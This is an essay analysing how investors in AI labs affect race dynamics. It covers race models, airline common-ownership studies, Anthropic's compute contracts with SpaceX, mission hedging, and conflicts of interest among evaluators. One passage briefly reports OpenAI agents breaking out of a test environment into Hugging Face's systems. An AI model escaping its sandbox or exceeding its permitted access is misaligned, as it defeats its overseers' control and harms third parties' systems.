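Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of their model but adds luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety level, A's chance of winning is exp(mk<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(mk<sub>A</sub>) + exp(mk<sub>B</sub>)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0, each team has an even chance. As m grows, the team with the higher k becomes certain to win, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

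That assumption accounts for the disagreement. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, full knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At that level, a team that gives up a tenth of the safety scale to get ahead of an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. In the invented example above, a similar sacrifice gave a 60% chance. When small leads matter less, a team that learns a rival is close behind has less to gain from cutting corners. A team that learns it is far ahead or far behind can cut fewer corners.

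It is hard to know whether a small lead would decide an AI race. DeepMind felt far ahead of OpenAI until ChatGPT came out, and by mid-2026 Musk thought Anthropic was in front, so past leads have not been permanent. But a laboratory whose AI does most of its research might be able to make a lead of a few months permanent. If so, monitoring could become more dangerous at the same time as investors most want it.

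Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Better information might have calmed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans how close the Soviets were in space, and they gave their own delayed satellite programme a higher priority. The researchers picked these cases to fit their model, so the cases illustrate it but do not test it.

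Information can also help by letting a company respond when a competitor slows down. Neither model includes this, because each team chooses its safety level only once. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and model the problem as one of timing, in which two companies develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. Neither goes beyond a definite limit if each can see at once that the other has stopped, but both may continue until disaster strikes if the news travels too slowly.

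Faster monitoring does not always help. If each company only moderately trusts the other, faster monitoring can tempt it to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and then neither stops early. In a later model, where companies can slow down and speed up again, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide its internal progress until release can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

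A stake in a rival would rarely give an investor the information these models require. The owner of one laboratory would need to know within days or weeks whether another had stopped a large training run, and be able to slow his own laboratory in return. Financial accounts arrive months late and show spending, not whether a training run has stopped. A direct agreement between laboratories to report their training runs, with someone to check the reports, would come much closer to providing that information.

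### Evidence from airlines and start-ups

All these theories assume that a company's executives care about its owners' stakes in other companies. Economists have argued for a decade about whether they do, mostly in the case of US airlines, because a few large fund managers own shares in most of them.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared ticket prices on individual airline routes between 2001 and 2014. They used an index, based on the work of O'Brien and Salop, that rises when the same investors own shares in competing airlines. They found that fares rose with the index, and estimated that overlapping ownership had made tickets 3% to 7% more expensive on the average route. To test whether the overlap caused the higher fares, they also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. The purchase increased the overlap on some routes more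 than others, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with fares.

The critics include O'Brien, one of the economists whose framework they used. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (O'Brien, 2019) says that the empirical work was "not well tethered to economic theory" and that nobody had settled how ownership turns into control. A set of slides, *Cross Ownership by Institutional Investors* (2019), says, "We do not know very well how to measure control." The index also includes each airline's market share, which can change for the same reasons as its fares. In 2022, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data. They traced the correlation to the market shares and found no sign that ownership itself raised fares.

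Even if the original estimate is right, it gives only limited support to the hope that shared investors will slow an AI race. An airline that charges 5% more for a ticket gives up much less than an AI developer that lets a competitor reach a huge prize first. Airline managers also have to worry about large shareholders voting against them, while Anthropic's founders hold a majority of its general votes.

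Venture capital investors usually have more influence than index funds, so start-ups are a closer comparison. Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor followed individual drug projects at start-ups whose investors also backed competitors. They found in 2023 that these investors held back projects and withheld money at whichever start-up had fallen behind. This avoided duplicate research but restrained only the laggard. A shared investor in AI who behaved the same way might leave fewer laboratories in the race without slowing the leader.

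Shared investors can also help companies grow. Ofer Eldar, Jillian Grennan and Katherine Waldock studied American states that had made it legally safer for an investor to back competing start-ups and help direct them. They found that start-ups with shared investors raised more money and failed less often. By contrast, in the study of surgical devices by Pahnke and colleagues, sharing an investor seemed to hold start-ups back. The effect may depend on whether the investor mainly spreads a start-up's secrets or helps it find money and expertise.

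The evidence is clearer when the buyer gets control. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found in 2021 that drug companies were less likely to continue developing a drug they had acquired if it overlapped with one of their own. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they studied were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer wanted to end future competition. So owners with control do stop rival projects, though these buyers did so to protect their profits.

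### Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX

Musk has a large financial interest in Anthropic, though he is not known to own any shares in it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents computers to Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the terms through both companies' filings. As first announced on 6 May 2026, the deal covered all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia graphics processors. By June it had grown to about 325,000 processors in two data centres, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

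Anthropic's October prospectus describes much larger agreements. Anthropic will pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that the companies can reduce or cancel the spending under certain conditions. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, given no earlier than January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

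The article takes its title from Musk's earlier description of Anthropic's AI, but his tone changed after the deal. On 9 July he said he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and that nobody had released a model as good as its best (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). He may have warmed to Anthropic because it was a customer paying more than a billion dollars a month. But Anthropic had also announced Mythos in April, so he may simply have been impressed. In September he supported Amodei's call to slow the development of the most advanced AI, which could reflect his old fears, his new business interests or xAI's lagging position.

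SpaceX gains a lot from the arrangement. In the third quarter of 2026, 34.5% of its $14.6 billion revenue came from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. SpaceX had just made its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to its AI business. The deal also lets SpaceX earn money from computers that would otherwise sit idle while it builds more. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (凤凰网, 2026), Musk planned to have more than a million processors running at Colossus 2 by the end of the year.

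This income gives Musk a different interest from a shareholder's. Someone who owned shares in both xAI and Anthropic could profit if both spent less on the race. As Anthropic's supplier, Musk earns more when Anthropic needs more computers, which it does when it races harder. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* makes the related argument that, for technologies that might threaten humanity's survival, combining competitors is good because it slows progress, while combining a company with its suppliers is bad. The SpaceX contracts are far from a merger, but they tie a laboratory to a supplier and give both a reason to expand. They may make Musk less eager to see Anthropic fail without making him want a slower race.

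How much he would lose if Anthropic failed also depends on who else would rent the computers. In June SpaceX told the American stock market regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers, because such computers were scarce, or use it for its own models. But it was explaining why it did not need to file the contracts, so it had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic. The contracts were also worth only $1.25 billion a month then, and it would be harder to find another customer for the current $3.1 billion.

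Musk's power over Anthropic comes from the right to end the agreements. On 28 May he described the original deal as a 180-day lease and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." If SpaceX gave notice as soon as the October terms allow, Anthropic would lose the first block of computers by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) warns that this could happen before replacement capacity is ready. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. It expected to spend about $45.8 billion on all its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, so it could not easily replace the lost computers elsewhere.

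Anthropic's defences against investors, the founders' voting majority and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, determine who runs the company, but they can't oblige SpaceX to keep supplying it with computers. In a dispute, Musk could ask for a higher price or take the computers back for xAI. He could also demand that Anthropic delay a model he considered dangerous. Being able to withhold the computers would give him more leverage over a leading laboratory than his DeepMind shares or OpenAI donations ever did.

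The contract would work badly as an emergency brake, though. A model due for release next week would be out long before the 90 days had passed, and Anthropic could run it on computers from Google or Amazon. Cutting Anthropic off might not slow the race as a whole either, because SpaceX could use the same processors to train xAI's models. Anthropic would also have good reason to treat even a sincere safety demand from Musk as an attack by a competitor.

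Cutting Anthropic off would cost SpaceX money too, unless it could find other customers quickly. If it could, Musk would lose little by carrying out the threat, but he would also have little financial reason to want Anthropic to do well. The more SpaceX depends on Anthropic's payments, the safer Anthropic is from being cut off.

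## How owning the shares changes the investor

Tallinn does not run an AI lab, so owning part of Anthropic can't make him race to build AI. But it may affect what he says about the company, how he judges it and whom he pays to study it. He defended his approach in an online discussion with several critics. Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, also took part.

### Investing to give

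Tallinn summed up his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He thinks Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute do much the same. He said he was open to improving the policy, but that any replacement had to account for three things. First, prominent AI founders can easily raise money, so without his investment Anthropic would probably have started with venture capital. Second, the amount he gives away depends on how rich he is. Third, his giving matters more if AI progresses quickly.

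Most of the argument depends on the claim about founders, because that claim implies that his investment did little harm. If it is wrong, his grants have to make up for any harm his investments do. The link between his wealth and his giving would justify buying anything profitable, including hotels, but only the point about fast progress is a reason to prefer AI.

One critic asked Tallinn whether the safety work he funded had made up for the extra competition Anthropic brought. Tallinn didn't claim that it had. He answered that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning it is miserable not to know whether an action helps or harms, and that the question keeps coming up at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants. The critic had counted $16 million of grants there in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said those figures leave out about half of his giving.

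### A hedge against fast AI

In 2017 Brigitte Roth Tran, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, named Tallinn's third reason "mission hedging". She argued that an environmental foundation might do better to hold extra oil shares than to avoid them, as such foundations usually do. Oil companies tend to earn most when they drill most, which is also when the foundation has the most damage to fight. Hauke Hillebrandt, a researcher in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good per dollar), later extended the idea to other causes, including AI.

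An invented example shows how the hedge works. A donor has $100 million to invest until he learns whether AI will progress slowly or fast, which are equally likely. Ordinary shares will be worth $100 million in either case. AI shares will be worth $50 million if progress is slow and $150 million if it is fast, so their average value is the same. Suppose $1 million of safety grants does one unit of good if progress is slow and three if it is fast. The ordinary shares then pay for 200 units of good on average, and the AI shares for 250.

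The advantage disappears if late money is less useful, or if the donor can't sell in time.

| Assumption about fast AI | Average good from ordinary shares | Average good from AI shares |
|---|---|---|
| Grants do three times as much good | 200 | 250 |
| Grants do half as much good, because little time remains | 75 | 62.5 |
| Grants do three times as much good, but the donor can't sell his AI shares in time | 200 | 25 |

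Tallinn accepts the problem in the bottom row. Another participant asked whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic, and whether he expected to before AI transformed or destroyed the world. He replied that shares he can't sell are a big constraint on his philanthropy, and that his policy "does not work too well" if very powerful AI arrives very soon. This concession is awkward because he also says his money matters most if such AI arrives early.

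Even in the top row, the hedge does only as much good as an extra $25 million of ordinary shares would. So if the donor's $100 million is new money for a laboratory, the hedge is worthwhile only if that money does less damage than $25 million of safety grants can repair.

He could avoid most of this problem by buying existing shares in a listed chipmaker such as Nvidia. He could sell them on any trading day, and they would probably also rise if AI progressed quickly. Mission hedging alone is therefore a weak argument for a private stake in Anthropic. The early stake turned out to be far more lucrative. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, 300 times its value in May 2023. But nobody could have counted on that in 2021, when most start-ups with a similar plan might have ended up worth nothing.

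Anthropic's share price is also an imperfect measure of the danger from AI. If a price war wiped out the company's profits while every developer's models kept improving, a donor who had relied on the shares as a hedge would have less money, and the danger would be no smaller.

### Why Wei Dai declined

Dai is a computer engineer who designed an early form of digital money and has written about the dangers of AI for many years. He gave three reasons for not investing in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans and its views on safety. He did not want to take part in something he thought raised the risk of human extinction. He was also afraid that investing would bias what he thought and said in the company's favour.

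Tallinn's claim that the founders could have found the money elsewhere does not answer any of these objections. If a venture capital firm had replaced Dai, Anthropic would have had the same money but not the approval of someone known for his caution. A person can also reasonably refuse to take part in something dangerous even if someone else would take his place, as people do when they refuse to work for arms manufacturers that have plenty of other applicants.

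Experiments that Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman published in 2010 support Dai's fear of bias. Participants valued a company while acting for one side of a deal. Their estimates favoured their own side even when they earned money for accuracy, which suggests that they believed those estimates. If investors are biased in the same way, disclosing a shareholding solves only part of the problem, because readers can allow for an investor's interest but the investor still doesn't know how much to correct their own opinion.

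Tallinn agreed that approval was a serious concern and said it had made him hesitate too. Around the time of the investment, he discussed it on a call with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. He still couldn't see that the world would be "obviously better" if he had declined, though he allowed that the difference might yet appear. That is a low standard, since an investment can avoid making the world obviously worse without doing any good.

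Tallinn and Dai also disagreed briefly about decision theory. Tallinn thought critics had a fair point if he should choose as though setting a policy for everyone in a similar position, since worried investors have more effect as a group than he has alone. Dai replied that he had not relied on this idea, because he doubts that one person's choice is linked closely enough to other people's. He said he trusts ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics more.

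### The price of speaking out

The critic who asked about Tallinn's grants also argued that shareholders find it socially harder to criticise a company later. He suggested that when Tallinn feared a start-up might do more harm than good but planned to invest anyway, Tallinn could publish his concerns first. Engineers thinking of joining would then know what to watch for, and outsiders could hold the executives to account.

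Tallinn replied that he could hardly remember having such concerns about any start-up outside AI. He thinks so many venture capitalists dismiss the danger partly because they are so used to start-ups being good for the world that they can't take an exception seriously. This theory is about other investors and doesn't answer the suggestion, which Tallinn did not say he would adopt.

It would be a good habit for any investor who buys shares to watch or steer an AI developer to publish a dated statement of his views before the purchase. Everyone, including the investor, could then compare it with his later opinions. Some founders would probably prefer a backer who kept his doubts private, so an investor who wants to take the place of indifferent investors might lose his place to one of them.

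An investor who gives all the proceeds to charity still has a conflict of interest. Suppose a donor holds $5 billion of Anthropic shares, plans to give it all away, and expects the price to fall by 1% if he publicly asks the company to stop. Speaking out would cost his charities $50 million. He could persuade himself that silence was his duty, whereas an investor protecting his own money might be ashamed to keep quiet. Selling early would free him to speak but end the hedge, which works only while his fortune depends on the company.

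### Moskovitz's transfer and Musk's "bribe"

Moving their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit protects Moskovitz and Tuna from the accusation that they defend the company to get richer. Moskovitz has not defended it much, and according to the New York Times story that Jacobine excerpts, he has said in several social media posts that he worries Anthropic, and AI in general, is advancing too quickly for society to control.

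The transfer still leaves the nonprofit with a donor's conflict of interest, because it can give away more if the shares rise. The nonprofit is still unnamed, and if it funds groups that study Anthropic, a grantee that doesn't know where its money came from can't disclose the financial tie.

Musk told a court in 2026 that an offer of shares from Altman "felt like a bribe", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026). Late in 2022, he had complained to Altman about Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which he called a "bait and switch". Altman answered, "I agree this feels bad," and offered him the chance to buy stock.

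Altman may have offered the shares to make peace with Musk, a co-founder whose donations had earned him none. But a large holding would have given Musk a reason to want the for-profit company to succeed and made a later lawsuit against it look odd. Musk was the plaintiff when he described the offer, so he had reason to present it in a bad light.

Musk still had a financial interest in OpenAI's fate without the shares. Within months he was starting xAI, which meant he stood to gain far more financially from OpenAI's failure than the stock would have earned him from its success. The judge called it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks his lawyers wanted to discuss.

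### Who can sell, and what they have promised to give

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 began to turn private stakes into spendable money. Lock-ups, which bar owners from selling for a set time after a listing, still cover most shares. From the first trading day, directors, officers, staff and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offer price, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Further releases from 15 December will bring the total to about 1.6 billion shares by 2 February. Another 1.7 billion can be sold after the company reports its 2026 results.

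Canelakes writes that most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end in mid-May 2027, and that the founders face one of up to 365 days. The founders could still sell some shares in the offering itself, and *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) put their planned sale at $1.75 billion. Tallinn has not said how much he can sell or when. He probably has only months to wait now, whereas before the listing his wait had no definite end.

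The promised gifts are enormous. At the offer price of $83 a share, they come to about $248 billion.

| Giver | Value at $83 a share | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable for giving; Anthropic owns the fund |
| Employees | $20 billion | Many can't give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic, matching employees' gifts | $46 billion | Depends on what employees give |
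| The seven founders | $112 billion | Not legally binding; no recipients or dates |

The figures for employees and matching gifts rest on a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes reports. About half of the staff take part, and Anthropic matches the shares they give three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Together, these gifts make up about 18% of the company's stock. *Elon Musk, Anthropic pledge to give away billions of dollars in shares* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a similar share, 20%, before the listing.

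Not all of this money will go to AI safety, and some may never reach anyone who would criticise Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might donate to traditional nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, for example people who lose their jobs to AI. Many employees care about global health or animal welfare. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who sees a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty.

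Even a small part of the money could greatly increase funding for AI safety, though. Tallinn told Hsu that the world probably spends less than $1 billion a year on it, compared with roughly $1 trillion on building AI. If employees' gifts and the matching shares pay out a tenth of their value each year, and 15% of that goes to safety, the field would receive about $1 billion more a year from a single laboratory's shares.

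The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that money for scrutinising AI companies would then shrink whenever their shares fell, just as the need for scrutiny grew. Supporters of mission hedging would expect less need for scrutiny after a crash, because AI would be progressing more slowly. Either could happen, since a crash caused by disappointing technology would reduce the danger, while one caused by a serious accident would leave investigators short of money when they had most to investigate.

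### Who pays the people who assess Anthropic

Organisations that might receive these gifts have very different rules on accepting them, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found in March 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large laboratories. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on gifts from laboratory employees.

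Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. The rule matters most for METR, because Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. METR will publish its findings, and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. The ban on shares removes the most obvious route for influence. But an Anthropic employee can still give to a fund that supports many safety groups, and a group that receives money from the fund may be careful not to offend donors whose names it doesn't know.

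Social ties can be harder to regulate than financial ones. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a building that also hosts AI lab staff. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, a power that would weaken METR's position even if its staff had no social ties to Anthropic.

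Coefficient Giving has a less direct tie. In November 2025 it granted $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate, and one Redwood scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

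Nobody has shown that Redwood's investigation of OpenAI was unfair. OpenAI chose Redwood itself, Coefficient's money came mostly from Facebook shares, and Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake months before the grant. A suspicious reader could still say that early backers of Anthropic had paid for an investigation of its main competitor. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that Redwood's kind of work would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle much of the new money, so Berger will probably face questions about its independence again.

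Transformer handles its financial ties openly. It states in the article that Coefficient is its main funder, and its publisher, the Tarbell Center, accepts no personal donations from employees of leading AI companies. Groups that assess Anthropic could adopt both practices at little cost, unless they are counting on such donations.

### Have the shares changed anyone's position?

There is no good evidence that owning Anthropic shares has changed any investor's public position, though several people suspect it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She may be right, but Coefficient's staff may instead have refused because they sincerely believe that street protests don't work, which they could believe whoever owned the shares.

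Critics have made a similar complaint about Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the 2026 revision of its safety policy. He has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and Transformer reports that critics call this motivated reasoning. Karnofsky has an unusually strong personal interest, since Anthropic pays him and his wife is its president. But his argument has merit, because a company is more likely to adopt a measure that doesn't slow it down.

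Tallinn's public record mostly counts against the suspicion. While holding Anthropic shares, he backed the 2023 call for a pause and a 2025 statement against rushing to build superintelligence. In 2026 he told Hsu that the leading companies were in a "cutthroat race" and that he was now trying to build popular demand for regulation. Regulation that slowed the companies would probably reduce the value of his stake.

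Bias could still affect smaller judgements. Tallinn speaks more warmly of Anthropic than of its competitors, and described OpenAI to Hsu as probably "mostly a Sam show". He may be right about both companies. He may also have invested in Anthropic because he already trusted its founders, in which case owning the shares didn't cause his good opinion of the company.

Investing in Anthropic has not made the AI safety movement generally loyal to the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the movement, which helped to create it. But many people in the movement own no shares, so their criticism is little evidence of how shareholders behave.

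Comparing an investor's statements before and after he bought shares would show the effect of ownership better than comparing Tallinn with Dai, who already had doubts about Anthropic when he turned it down. Even this is difficult for Tallinn, because he first invested in DeepMind in 2011, only about two years after he met Yudkowsky and began to take up AI risk.

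## Whether these investments sped up AI development

People who feared AI helped start the competition that now worries them. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk funded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Partly because he distrusted Google, Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight. Some of OpenAI's researchers left, partly because they had come to distrust its leaders, and founded Anthropic with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and later FTX. Musk also fell out with OpenAI and, partly out of distrust, started a fourth competing laboratory, xAI, in 2023.

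This history doesn't show what would have happened without the investors, so it doesn't establish that they caused the race. An investment can also change how many companies compete, or how carefully they work, without changing how fast the technology improves. For example, a fifth laboratory that only repeated what the other four already knew would add a competitor but advance AI very little.

### How much money the investors added

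An investment increases a company's funding only by the amount that nobody else would have supplied. Anthropic's first round raised $124 million. If other investors would have supplied 90% of that, the actual investors added the remaining 10%, or $12.4 million.

Nobody can observe what others would have done, so the table uses two guesses.

| Investment or gift | Amount | Added if others would have supplied 90% | Added if others would have supplied half |
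|---|---|---|---|
| Musk to DeepMind | $5 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Musk to OpenAI | $38 million | $3.8 million | $19 million |
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | $30 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| Anthropic's first round | $124 million | $12.4 million | $62 million |
| FTX to Anthropic | $500 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Total | $697 million | $69.7 million | $348.5 million |

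Even if no one else would have provided this money, the total is less than the $1 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI in 2019. The table leaves out Tallinn's investment in DeepMind because the amount is not public. It counts all of Anthropic's first round, although some of that money came from people such as Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, who may not have shared Tallinn's fears.

Tallinn's aim of displacing money from people who don't care can succeed at one company and still leave AI development as a whole with more money. If the investors displaced 90% of Anthropic's first round, other people kept $111.6 million that they would have put into the company. If those people then put a quarter of it, $27.9 million, into other AI developers, the investors added $40.3 million to the field, over three times the $12.4 million they added to Anthropic.

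An early backer also provides more than money. A respected backer helps a start-up recruit, and an early investment may let it begin a year sooner. Once the start-up exists, its competitors may work faster because of it. These effects depend little on the size of the investment, and for most of the laboratories in the chain they matter more than the money.

### DeepMind and the plan to spend a lead

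Thiel's money was the hardest to replace, since Hassabis had nobody else to ask in 2010. According to one account, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI introduced Thiel to DeepMind. If that introduction was decisive, the people most worried about AI helped the company more by making it than by later buying shares. Musk and Tallinn invested later and held much smaller stakes, and there is no evidence that DeepMind would have failed without them.

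AI research would have advanced without DeepMind. Google, Microsoft and Baidu were all bidding for Geoffrey Hinton in 2012, without prompting from any investor worried about AI. But few people at the time were trying to build general AI, and DeepMind made that ambition respectable. This probably sped the field up somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much.

Hassabis had a plan that might have justified the speed. Tallinn said on Hsu's podcast that Hassabis wanted DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and use the lead to make AI safer. A laboratory that is two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to two years on safety and still be first, but a three-month lead allows only three months.

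In Tallinn's view, the plan failed once OpenAI was founded, followed by Anthropic and xAI. People and ideas moved between the companies, so none of them stayed far ahead, and a company that slowed down would have dropped out of the race while the others continued. If he is right, OpenAI's founding did more damage than any other event in the chain of events.

The plan probably would not have worked even without OpenAI. Google owned DeepMind and would have had to agree to stop, probably while its shareholders watched a valuable product sit unused. Hassabis also had to be ahead in the right technology, but DeepMind underestimated large language models and fell behind in them around 2019. Without OpenAI, it might have had more time to catch up, but Facebook and the Chinese companies would have had more time as well.

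A lone leader would also have had enormous power. Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* collects court documents showing how much OpenAI's circle feared Hassabis. In February 2018, Zilis wrote to Musk that there was a "very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could meaningfully do so. In undated notes, Altman mentioned the "race dynamics" with Hassabis and wrote "gotta get there first".

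Altman's note shows the problem with using a second laboratory as a check on the first. A competitor restrains a company mainly by threatening to overtake it, rather than by forbidding something as a regulator can, and that threat gives both companies a reason to hurry. This may still be better than leaving one company in charge, particularly when no regulator is willing to act, but anyone who founds a laboratory for this reason should expect to speed up AI development.

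### Hassabis's warning to Musk

Hassabis warned Musk about OpenAI within weeks of its launch. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces Hassabis's message of 2 January 2016, which discussed OpenAI's promise to publish its work. He wrote that open sourcing AI would not "somehow magically solve the safety problem" and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to a longer blog post making the argument and asked Musk to respond to it.

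Sutskever, who had just joined OpenAI, summarised the post for Musk. It described a possible "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes extremely capable in a very short time. According to the post, if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind first. Sutskever didn't dispute this, and answered that OpenAI would become less open as it came closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied, "Yup".

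Hassabis had a commercial interest in being believed, because he was warning a new competitor about openness, its most attractive selling point. He also didn't claim in his email that a second laboratory was dangerous in itself. OpenAI later stopped publishing much of its research, which reduced the danger he described. But the exchange shows that its founders accepted some risk from openness because it helped them hire.

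### Hiring and the race for larger models

OpenAI could probably have started without Musk's money, since other donors gave more than twice as much. His help with recruiting may have been harder to replace. In pre-trial testimony quoted by PC Gamer, Musk called Sutskever "the most crucial recruit" and said Sutskever had changed his mind several times about leaving Google. Page, Hassabis and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, tried hard to keep him. Musk said Sutskever's departure ended his friendship with Page, though other accounts blame their quarrel about digital minds.

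Musk was suing OpenAI when he gave this testimony, so he had reason to stress how much he had done for it. But if he did persuade Sutskever, that probably mattered more than his $38 million. OpenAI might have started without either of them, though as a smaller laboratory with less chance of catching Google.

Hiring a researcher from Google doesn't obviously speed up AI, because Google loses that researcher's work. But competition for staff speeds up research indirectly by spreading ideas between companies, raising pay, which draws more people into the field, and pushing employers to offer their researchers more computers. In February 2016, Musk wrote to his OpenAI co-founders, "Whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me." Google had outbid its competitors for Hinton years earlier, so OpenAI intensified competition that already existed.

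The evidence that OpenAI's research sped up AI development is much stronger. The critic who questioned Tallinn online about his grants has made the case in detail, relying heavily on a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. Dario Amodei helped lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all 10,000 graphics processors in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a project using a few dozen was considered large. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually.

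Amodei's reasoning resembled Hassabis's. He argued that OpenAI should build the larger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that a safety-minded team would be ahead and have time to be careful. OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. That January, his team had published a paper on "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more data, more computing power and a larger size. Four of Anthropic's seven founders worked on it. Any competitor could learn from the paper that spending more would probably produce better models.

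According to Hao, GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Google's leaders rejected a proposal to combine their efforts in one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT was released. Chinese companies also waited until ChatGPT came out. Hao concludes that no other company would have made OpenAI's bet when it did, and the critic guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because of OpenAI. An Anthropic employee replied that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic.

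The slow reactions of Google and the Chinese companies are good evidence that OpenAI moved first and others followed. A speedup of "a few years" is harder to support, because Google might have built something similar a year or two later. It had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT was based, and already had the computers and a head of research who wanted a larger model. Still, OpenAI's effect on speed is the best-supported link in the chain.

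The investors' responsibility for this is less clear. Microsoft supplied the supercomputer, and Musk had left the board two years before GPT-3. Open Philanthropy had a director on the board throughout, and its support made OpenAI a more acceptable employer for people who worried about AI. But OpenAI's leaders and employees, including some of those most concerned about safety, made the decision to scale up so quickly.

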